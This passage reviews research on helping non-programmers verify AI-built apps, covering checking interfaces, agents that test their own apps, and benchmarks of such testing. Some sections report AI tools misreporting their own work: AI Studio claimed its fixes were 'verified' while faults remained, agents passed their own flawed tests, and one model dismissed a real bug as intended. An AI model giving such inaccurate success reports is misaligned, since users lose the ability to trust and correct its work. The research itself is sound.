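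*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to whole Python programs. Its system translates the code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the text keeps the program's conditions, loops and formulas. A language model describes calls to outside libraries, because their names often mean little to a reader.

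Users don't have to read all of this text. The system links its lines to sentences in the original request, and a language model checks for mismatches, such as a missing step or a formula the user didn't request. The system then flags these lines for the user, who can accept a suggested fix, keep the line as is, or explain what they meant. After the user approves the text, another program searches for inputs that would violate any properties stated in it, for example that a sorted list must contain the same items as the original.

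Yuan and colleagues first studied about 200 bugs from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% to 83% of the bugs could be recognised from the English text. Almost half of these arose because the request left something open, such as whether to keep certain records. The programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, so non-programmers would probably notice fewer bugs.

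The share of tasks with a correct program rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. But the "user" in these trials was a language model that could only answer the system's questions and had access to a correct program. The trials therefore show that the questions often concern real faults, but they did not test whether people can answer them.

Eight people, four of them with little programming experience, also tried the system and three competing methods. Each person did eight tasks, so each method was used only 16 times. Yuan and colleagues report that their system improved the results with real users too, and participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code. The paper doesn't report separate results for the four people with little experience, who most resemble the users of an app builder.

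The system may also ask too many questions. With GPT-5.4, it asked about nine questions per ordinary task and 86 per task that required reproducing a trading strategy from a finance paper. Between half and two-thirds of the questions led to a change in the code, but the system asked roughly one for every four lines. At that rate, a household budget app with 2,000 lines would produce about 500 questions, and few people would answer that many.

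### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because millions of people who don't consider themselves programmers write formulas in them. GridBook, a spreadsheet tool that turns written requests into formulas, let users see the request, the formula and the result, but they mostly judged the formula by "eyeballing" the result, without reading the formula or testing it rigorously. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues discuss this in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (2022), part of which later appeared online as *Beyond The Final Answer* (2025). They warn that people with little confidence in their computer skills might overestimate the AI's accuracy.

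An older method called "what you see is what you test" makes this kind of checking more systematic. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (2024) describes it as a way to build white-box testing, which is guided by a program's internal structure, into the use of spreadsheets. The user ticks a value that looks right, and the spreadsheet colours the cell to show how much of the formula's logic the ticked values have exercised. If a formula handles refunds differently from bills, the cell stays the colour for "partly tested" until the user ticks a result that includes a refund.

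A cell colour that shows how fully a formula has been tested would remind users to try a refund without having to read the formula. But the colour depends on the user's own ticks. Someone who ticks a plausible but wrong total marks it as tested, which could strengthen their false sense that it has been verified. The method also can't point out missing logic. If the AI never wrote a rule for refunds, testing ordinary bills may be enough to give the cell its "fully tested" colour.

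ColDeco, an experimental Excel add-in, breaks an AI's calculation into intermediate steps. In one example, a user asks for a column with everyone's initials, and the first rows look fine. ColDeco groups the rows by how the code behaves on them and displays one row from each group. Nine rows have correct initials, but two are blank because those people have no middle name. The user can then open "helper columns" for the first letters of each name to see where the calculation fails.

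A description of the method wouldn't have revealed this fault, because "the first letter of each name" is what the user wanted. ColDeco finds the unusual rows in the user's own data, and the blank cell makes the error obvious. An app is harder to check this way because next month's entries don't exist yet.

In *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), 24 spreadsheet users each checked four AI-generated columns, with seven minutes for each column. They had the helper columns for two of the tasks but not the other two. Across both conditions, participants recognized the two correct columns as correct in 43 of 48 attempts. For the two faulty columns, they succeeded in only 20 of 48 attempts, gave a wrong diagnosis in 12 and ran out of time in 16.

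The helper columns didn't measurably improve these results. On one faulty column, about whether television shows met certain popularity scores, two of 12 people with helper columns diagnosed the fault, compared with seven of 12 without them. Users had to expand the calculation four times to reach the relevant values, which may explain the poor result. The helper-column group made more wrong diagnoses, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the helper columns showed no sign of harm on the other faulty column.

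Participants nevertheless liked the helper columns, rating them 4.5 out of 5 on average for seeing intermediate values. One called them a "show-your-work button". High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a checking tool works. The study had no comparison group without ColDeco, because the researchers thought its features would "likely be trivially better" than nothing. That assumption was worth testing, given the results for helper columns.

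Eighteen of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers, so non-programmers may do worse. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) points out another obstacle to using spreadsheet methods for apps. Spreadsheet users can judge the output directly, but when software is spread over many files, people have to read or run it to find out what it does. An app might calculate the average in one file, store expenses in another and control who can read them in a third.

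### Asking the user about examples

Examples can expose ambiguities in a request written in ordinary language. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which shows users examples to judge before it shows them any code. Suppose a user wants a program that recognises lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". TiCoder shows them "aa_bb_cc" to accept or reject. If the user meant exactly two groups of letters, they reject it, and TiCoder discards every version of the program that accepts three.

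TiCoder chooses its questions by having a language model write several versions of the program and a set of test inputs, then running every test on every version. It prefers the test that divides the versions most evenly between passing and failing, and scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger one. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, while a test that one passes and four fail scores 0.25. The more even split removes at least two versions whichever way the user answers.

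For the budget app, such a tool might propose a test with a $600 budget, a $45 bill and a $20 refund, then ask whether $535 should remain. The user says no, because the refund should leave $575, and the tool discards every version that counts refunds as spending. The user can do this without reading code or thinking of the refund test themselves.

Fakhoury's team tested TiCoder on 15 people, all of whom could program. Each person did three tasks, with a different kind of help for each. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five written by AI. The table gives the averages.

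| Help from the tool | Correctness (0 to 1) | Time | Confidence (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 13.5 |
| Proposes a result for the user to confirm or reject | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 15.9 |
| Asks the user to supply the result | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 15.9 |

Confirming or rejecting proposed results more than doubled the rate of correct judgments, a statistically significant improvement (p = .001). Supplying results also improved the rate, but not significantly. Participants reported less mental effort with both kinds of help than with none. Two participants without help wrote their own tests for the underscore task but couldn't find one that exposed the bug.

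The researchers chose the tasks so that each test would eliminate at least one wrong program. People who answered correctly had only three or four programs to examine instead of five, which accounts for part of the benefit. The tool is still useful for removing wrong programs, but it may not have made people better at judging the rest.

One task shows why a proposed result can be both helpful and risky. The program had to find the smallest whole number missing from a list, starting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have approved 3 if the tool had proposed it. But in another task everyone rejected a wrong proposal, so they weren't approving everything.

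If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. People who supplied results were as confident, on average, as those who confirmed them, though they were right less often. Group averages can't show who was overconfident, but they suggest that taking part in a check can reassure people even when they get it wrong. Fakhoury's team recommends letting users skip questions they can't answer.

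TiCoder also depends on disagreement between the versions. If all five divide the year's spending by twelve, every test of the average scores zero, so the tool has no reason to ask the user about it. This may happen more often with better models, because their programs are more likely to agree even when none of them does what the user meant. Such a test could still be useful if the tool showed it to the user.

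### Marking the doubtful parts

Another approach is to highlight the parts of the AI's work that are most likely to be wrong, as a spellchecker underlines words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with Python experience three AI-written programs to correct, with up to ten minutes for each. Each person saw one program with no highlights, one that highlighted the words the language model had given the lowest probability, and one that highlighted the words programmers were most likely to change.

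| Highlights | Average share of tests passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 9.28 minutes |
| Words the model was least sure of | 30.0% | 9.58 minutes |
| Words programmers were likely to change | 50.0% | 8.61 minutes |

People were significantly faster with highlights on likely changes than with highlights on the model's own uncertainty. The uncertainty highlights gave no measurable benefit over having no highlights. The differences in correctness were not statistically significant.

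A language model can assign a low probability to a correct word, for instance when a variable could have many reasonable names. It can also assign a high probability to a mistake. In one program, highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked several correct words and missed the error, an extra "0" elsewhere.

The more useful highlights were based on edits by six earlier participants who had corrected the same programs. The researchers highlighted a word if at least four of the six had changed it, which made the highlights close to an answer key. A new budget app has no such record of corrections. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that toolmakers could use large amounts of usage data to learn which code people tend to edit. That might work for programmers, but makers of app builders whose users rarely touch the code would have to rely on complaints, and users don't complain about errors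 they haven't noticed.

Even the better highlights could mislead users. If a participant removed the highlighted "0", the program would pass all the provided tests but still fail on an edge case the tests didn't cover. A user who assumed the highlights marked every problem would stop checking and miss this error.

An app could mark uncertain results for non-programmers, who couldn't use highlights in code. Gordon's team cites an experiment with an AI search tool that coloured measurements by the model's confidence. The colours helped people spot wrong information faster. A budget app could mark its monthly average the same way, but the user would still have to work out the right figure.

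### Making people think before they accept

In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven ways to add friction, meaning a small amount of work that people must do before they can use the AI's code. One gives learners scrambled lines of code to put in order, another plants errors for them to find and fix, and a third has them predict the values of variables as the program runs. In "Lead-and-Reveal", the AI asks what should happen at each step and shows the code for that step only after the learner has answered.

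The researchers compared the seven designs with ordinary AI-generated code in a study of 82 students from programming courses. Lead-and-Reveal and the prediction exercise offered the best balance between learning and effort. In a second study with 42 students, Lead-and-Reveal brought students' estimates of their ability closer to their actual ability without increasing their mental load.

Ability here meant writing similar code without AI. The studies aimed to improve learning, so they don't show that friction helps people find faults in an AI's program. A student can become more realistic about their own skills and still accept a wrong total in a budget app. Most people who ask for a budget app also don't want to learn programming.

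The prediction exercise could still be adapted for people who can't read code. The preview could ask users to enter the balance they expect before it displays the new one. Users would find it harder to accept a wrong total that contradicts a number they have just worked out. This would help only with sums they can do, and would soon become tiresome if repeated after every expense. Kazemitabaar and colleagues mention earlier research in which making people justify their decisions reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked those designs less.

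### Settling the requirements first

If the AI misunderstands a request at the start, checking the finished work catches the mistake late. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead questions the user before the AI writes any code. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI on tasks they couldn't do or check themselves. The system divides a request for a website into a tree of small topics, such as the main features, business rules and design. The user chooses between options or ranks them, and can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system adapts later questions to earlier answers, then writes a detailed requirements document for the AI to follow.

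To test the system, the researchers created requirements for 37 websites based on real ones. They compared the system with coding tools that asked no questions and with an ordinary conversation. The table shows the share of the intended requirements included in the document.

| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
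| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The question tree did best with all three models. Its relative improvement over the better of the two alternatives was 33% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude. The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares Gemini's question tree with its ordinary conversation, which did unusually badly.

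This experiment also simulated its users, with a language model that had the intended requirements. One hired non-expert completed ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions, but the researchers had given this person the requirements too. People at home often discover what they want only when they see it, like the programmer who realised while trying a chat app that it needed a stop button.

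Zhou's team then had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. According to an AI judge, sites built without the questions met 33.8% of the requirements, and sites built with them met 65.6%, so about a third were still missing or wrong. The system checks what the AI should build but doesn't check the code. The researchers warn that an early misunderstanding can grow as later questions build on it.

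A requirements document could still give someone using a preview something to compare the app with, as the schoolteacher's specification did for the school-trip app. For the budget app, two questions could be whether the monthly average should count months with no entries and who may open the couple's receipts.

### Comparing the designs

None of these experiments reported how well people found each class of error, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on how the designs work.

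| Design | Suggests what to check | Helps with the right answer | Most promising for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation in clear steps | Partly | No | Errors of meaning |
| Verifiable literate programming | Yes | Partly, by suggesting fixes | Input-dependent errors and errors of meaning |
| "What you see is what you test" | Yes | No | Input-dependent errors |
| ColDeco | Yes | Partly, by displaying intermediate values | Input-dependent errors |
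| TiCoder | Yes | Partly, by proposing results | Input-dependent errors |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Yes | No | Errors a programmer can recognise in the code |
| Scalable interactive oversight | No | Yes, by recording what the user wants | Errors of meaning and unstated access rules |

People can usually spot a button that does nothing without these interfaces. For errors that appear only with certain inputs, TiCoder's approach looks most suitable for non-programmers. It shows users an unusual case and lets them judge whether the result is right, and it is supported by better evidence from real people than the other designs. It should work well for refunds, where most users can do the arithmetic, but would help much less with a mortgage calculator, where the arithmetic is harder.

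Errors of meaning are harder to find because the knowledge needed to recognize them has to come from the user, an expert or some other reliable source. Scalable interactive oversight collects the user's wishes, but it can't supply facts they don't know. If someone asks for a tax calculator and answers "don't know" to a question about tax brackets, the AI has to supply the answer. The requirements document may then contain the same mistake as the app, in which case checking the app against the document wouldn't reveal it.

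For errors that the preview doesn't show, asking users who should have access at least gives the app builder a rule to test. The couple might answer that only they should see their receipts, and the app builder could turn this into an example: "A stranger opens the link. Should they see the receipts?" Their answer settles the policy, but a person or an automated test still has to try to open the receipts as a stranger to check that the app enforces it.

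## AI tools that test their own apps

Some toolmakers now have their agents use the apps they have just built, fix what fails and report back. In an expense app made for a couple, for example, the agent can try to open the couple's receipts as a stranger, or enter a refund and check the new balance, without the couple's help. The user then judges the app partly by the tool's own test report.

### How an agent tests an app

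Replit launched self-testing in September 2025. According to Replit's *App Testing*, the user sees a browser preview in which Agent moves its cursor around the app, clicks buttons and enters invented data. Agent then fixes the problems it finds and writes a summary. The user can replay the session as a video and jump to any part of it.

Agent tests only when it estimates that enough has changed, not after every message. Testing costs extra, works for only two kinds of web app, and is off in the cheaper "Lite" mode. If Agent gets stuck, for instance at a sign-in screen, it asks the user to take over. If nobody responds within ten minutes, Agent skips the step, or ends the test if it can't continue without that step, so everything behind the sign-in screen could go untested.

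Replit had a good reason to make its AI tool test the apps it builds. AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk by Replit's Michele Catasta describe "painted doors", which are features that look finished but aren't connected to anything. A button may have no code behind it, or a screen may display invented data instead of records from the database. A user finds the dead button by clicking it, but might not notice that a budget chart shows invented spending if the figures are plausible.

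In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the AI first generated them, according to ZenML's summary of Replit's work. If faults were independent, an app with ten features would have less than a 3% chance of working throughout. Newer models presumably do better. ZenML also reports that non-technical users couldn't spot these faults in the code and found manual testing tedious.

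Google's Antigravity, a platform for developers, puts more emphasis on the evidence. Its agents produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google presents as an alternative to scrolling through logs. Google calls these reports on the work "artifacts", but Willison points out that they are nothing like Claude's artifacts. When an agent finishes, it writes a "Walkthrough" that lists the completed features and validation results, according to Google's tutorial. Google's Kevin Hou explained in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that the agent can also use its own recording to spot a visual problem and try again.

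An agent that can use a browser may still not do so. *Partial Routing* (2026) describes tests on 15 apps based on requests from Replit users. The lead model, which could hand work to other models, opened a browser in between one and nine of the 15 builds, depending on its instructions. The apps scored 88.1 when it opened a browser in one build and 87.9 when it did so in nine, so more browser testing did not clearly mean better apps. These results come from a single run.

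### How many bugs the agents find

Testing agents, like people, have difficulty choosing what to try and recognising a wrong result. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both on 200 open-source web apps, each containing a real bug that its developers later fixed. The researchers chose bugs that were hard to find but obvious once seen. Each agent got the code, a running copy of the app, a browser, and a vague request to find and fix issues in one area.

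The best of 15 agents, which used Grok 4.6, fixed the target bug without breaking nearby features in 59.0% of the apps. Agents using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did so in 56.5%. The table shows where agents fell short, averaged over 14 of them.

| Stage the agent reached | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Found the feature containing the bug | 75.4% |
| Identified the wrong behaviour | 50.0% |
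| Found the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Fixed it and kept nearby features working | 40.8% |

In Focalboard, a project management tool, a board shared with another user never appeared in that user's sidebar. The person sharing it saw nothing wrong, so exposing the bug took nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents that all reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed the bug, GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided the sidebar was meant to be empty because the app's existing tests treated that as correct.

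The agents were much better at repairing bugs than at finding them. When the researchers described the bug and the expected behaviour to five of the agents, each succeeded in about 96% of the apps, compared with 35.0% to 51.5% without the description. A user who notices that a partner can't see the shared budget, and says so clearly, is therefore giving the agent the information it is worst at finding itself.

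The benchmark counts only one known bug per app, so an agent gets no credit for fixing others. The agents were also explicitly told to test in the browser. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser for only two of the 200 apps and GLM 5.3 for six. GLM's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, while Luna's barely changed.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, used apps closer to those from an app builder. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 102. Human testers listed the bugs they found. AI testers then found a substantial number that the humans had missed, and people checked these reports before adding them to the list. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 42.57 out of 100 for finding the listed bugs.

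Each model also passed or failed each app overall. The published rates imply that 79 apps had known bugs and 23 had none. Opus 4.7 failed 74 of the faulty apps, but also 12 of the 23 clean ones. Of the 16 apps it passed, five had known bugs. A pass was therefore useful evidence but not a guarantee, even though the tester had not written the apps in the same session, which removed one possible source of bias.

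Neither benchmark scored people on the same task, so they don't show whether 2026 models test apps better than people do. People and agents may also be good at finding different kinds of bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers of software projects fix. Agents were more likely to find faulty logic that made a program subtly wrong, while maintainers more often fixed observable failures and mismatches with the program's description. If that also holds for household apps, an agent could find bugs that a user trying the preview might miss.

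### Following a written test

Agents do far better when someone else decides what to test. To grade the repairs, Yao's team gave an AI judge step-by-step instructions and a definition of success. One example was to sign in as the second user and look for the shared board in the sidebar. Three such judges were right almost every time on buggy and correctly repaired versions of the apps, and the cheapest cost $0.16 per app.

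*WebTestPilot* (2026) tested a system that checks apps against written specifications. The system caught 96% of the bugs researchers had inserted into four web apps, and 96% of its alarms were correct. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a testing agent never passed a broken app but raised five false alarms.

These results show that agents can carry out tests well, but not that they can choose the tests that matter. *From Runnable to Shippable* also had an AI write tests from the requirements. The tests covered 88.9% of the features on a reference list. Many of the gaps involved details missing from the request, such as confirmation messages or whether an update was saved, both of which would matter to someone using a budget app.

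*EvoWeb* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with people's and found exact agreement in 87% of 100 tests of individual functions. But the people judged from the browser agent's screenshots and recorded actions instead of using the apps themselves, so if the agent failed to scroll down to an error, neither the person nor the AI judge would have seen it.

An agent can also make a working app look broken by operating it badly. Li and colleagues found that browser agents sometimes reported a task as impossible because they had failed to operate the page. When a tool repairs its own apps, a false alarm mostly wastes time, but it can also lead the tool to change correct code.

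### When the tester shares the builder's mistake

An AI-generated budget app might divide five months of spending by twelve. If a household has spent $6,000, the app displays a monthly average of $500 instead of $1,200. If the same AI then writes a test that expects $500, the app passes. A recording of the test would not reveal the error, because it would show the app working as the AI intended.

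*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that faults in AI-written code often reappear in tests written afterward. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), tests that a model wrote after faulty code found only about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote independently. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most of the programs that failed the researchers' hidden tests had passed the agent's own tests.

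When an agent keeps repairing an app until its tests pass, a pass also becomes weaker evidence that the app works. Training a model against simple tests has a similar effect.

Such mistakes can accumulate as users keep asking for changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests based on the history of real Python projects. The agents could write and run their own tests but did not see whether their work passed a separate set of hidden tests. They completed 66% to 84% of the requests, depending on the model, but ended with a fully working program in only 51% of the sequences on average. The agents failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code, partly because those requests tended to be harder.

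### Whether a second model helps

Models did barely better than guessing when Cuadron and Gupta had them review one another's solutions. Each of the ten models reviewed correct and incorrect solutions from all ten, without being told which model had written each one, and the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions, while three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

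These cases were unusually hard because an agent had already submitted every wrong solution as finished. A second model might do better on ordinary mistakes, but the purpose of a second check is to catch the ones the first agent misses.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, instead found a benefit from writing tests in a separate conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. The same model then wrote new tests in a separate conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. The researchers counted how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests caught.

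| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model, starting afresh | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, starting afresh | 85.1% |

The improvement from a fresh start was statistically significant (p = .006), but it came from only a few faults, and one of the three services showed no difference. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that a second company's model is useless. GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens, so it may have done less testing.

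More importantly, the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment measured how well fresh tests catch what the builder's own tests missed. It didn't test what happens when the builder and verifier misread the specification in the same way. When the verifier worked from the specification before seeing any code, it raised at least one question about unclear requirements in 91.1% of runs, but no version of the verifier asked whether an administrator should be able to see other people's documents. Similarly, someone using an app builder can't count on the AI to ask who may see the receipts.

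A fixed specification can prevent the builder from changing the requirements to suit its code, but it helps with a misreading only if it includes the right rule. "Show average monthly spending" doesn't specify what to divide by when there are only five months of data, so a second model could easily repeat the builder's mistake of dividing by twelve. If the user adds that $6,000 over five months should give $1,200, any competent tester can catch the mistake.

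Security needs its own specified tests or scanners, because an agent that uses an app like its owner won't normally request other people's records.

### The school-trips app

Two papers about the app that a primary-school teacher made with Google AI Studio describe the tool's claims about its own work in unusual detail. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, from October 2026, the tool built the Romanian-language app in about seven minutes and reported that the app met every requirement. The specification allowed only students born after 2013, but the app enforced this only in the calendar, and users could type in any date, including a future one. They could also move a trip to the year 2030 or the year 1. In two financial tables, every column heading was one place too far to the left.

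The November paper *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes what happened when the testers sent the tool three successive lists of faults and requests.

| List | AI Studio's description of its changes | What the testers then found |
|---|---|---|
| First | "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled" | Any birth date still accepted; backups that Microsoft Access couldn't open; missing subtotals |
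| Second | "successfully completed and verified" | Backups still unreadable in Access; a script looking for the wrong file name; one report still without the subtotals |
| Third | "implemented and verified" | All tests passed, apart from a minor copying feature they decided not to pursue |

All three of the tool's replies included the word "verified", but it was close to true only in the last, so it did not help the testers tell a faulty version from a sound one. They found the faults by going through the specification and each earlier list item by item, including features the tool had added without being asked. They then retested the whole app in case a repair had broken something else.

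The teacher, who had no programming background, did about 80% of this work. The other tester, a computer engineer, checked the database, the queries, and the backup and restore functions. The engineer found that AI Studio had added a rule to the exported database script so that deleting a record also deletes every record that depends on it. In a database built from that script, deleting a county could erase hundreds of records in seven other tables. Someone testing only the app's screens might not have discovered the rule until after it had deleted data.

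The work took more than 56 hours, far longer than the seven minutes of generation would suggest. The engineer built a similar app in Access in about four hours, not counting any testing. The teacher's time may still have been well spent, since most people don't have an engineer at home who could build the app for them.

Mancas and Mancas write that they have proved that non-developers can obtain a bug-free app this way, but one app can't prove that, and its makers were its only reported testers in the final round. The teacher was also a skilled Access user and had an expert to cover the database. The case is good evidence that a tool can repeatedly report success when obvious faults remain, and that a patient non-programmer can find many of them, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

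### Recordings and "tests passed" messages

A user learns more from a recording than from a message that all tests passed. Someone watching Agent enter three grocery bills can notice that it never tried a refund. But the user still has to think of refunds, and watching a cursor move smoothly through an app may be as reassuring as trying it themselves. The user may also miss the recording, because when Agent tests in the background, Replit puts the video in the view for that task rather than in the main conversation.

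No published experiment seems to have tested whether recordings or "tests passed" messages improve users' judgment or only raise their confidence. Sion and April write that a user study is still needed to establish whether a detailed evidence report leads to better-calibrated decisions than ordinary test results do. The literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* found a similar gap in the evidence on safeguards in general. Several of the favourable results it collected were for whole tools, so they don't show what any one safeguard contributed.

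*From Watching to Steering* (2026) studied 20 people who had used coding agents. They looked at records of ten real coding sessions, either as a visual summary or as ordinary logs. The researchers report that the visual summary helped people find errors and understand their causes, and made them more efficient at both. This suggests that the way evidence is presented matters. But the experiment compared two displays of an agent's work, so it can't show whether either is better than using the finished app, or whether people would notice if a report of success were wrong.

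In a direct test, researchers could give non-programmers the same apps and randomly vary what comes with them: nothing, a "tests passed" message, a recording, or a list of what the agent tried and expected. If the "tests passed" message led people to stop checking sooner and accept more faulty apps, it would be harmful even if every test it reported had passed.

There is a reasonable case for the list, although no one has yet run such an experiment. A line such as "$600 budget, $45 bill, $20 refund: expected $535" can expose a misunderstanding, as TiCoder's examples can, and the couple can see from "not tested: opening the link from another account" what to try next.

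Users who find a fault are better off reporting it before asking for the next feature. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a message saying only that verification had failed, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of successful sequences from 51% to 59%. Naming the failed test worked better than repeating the message. False alarms did little damage. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working.
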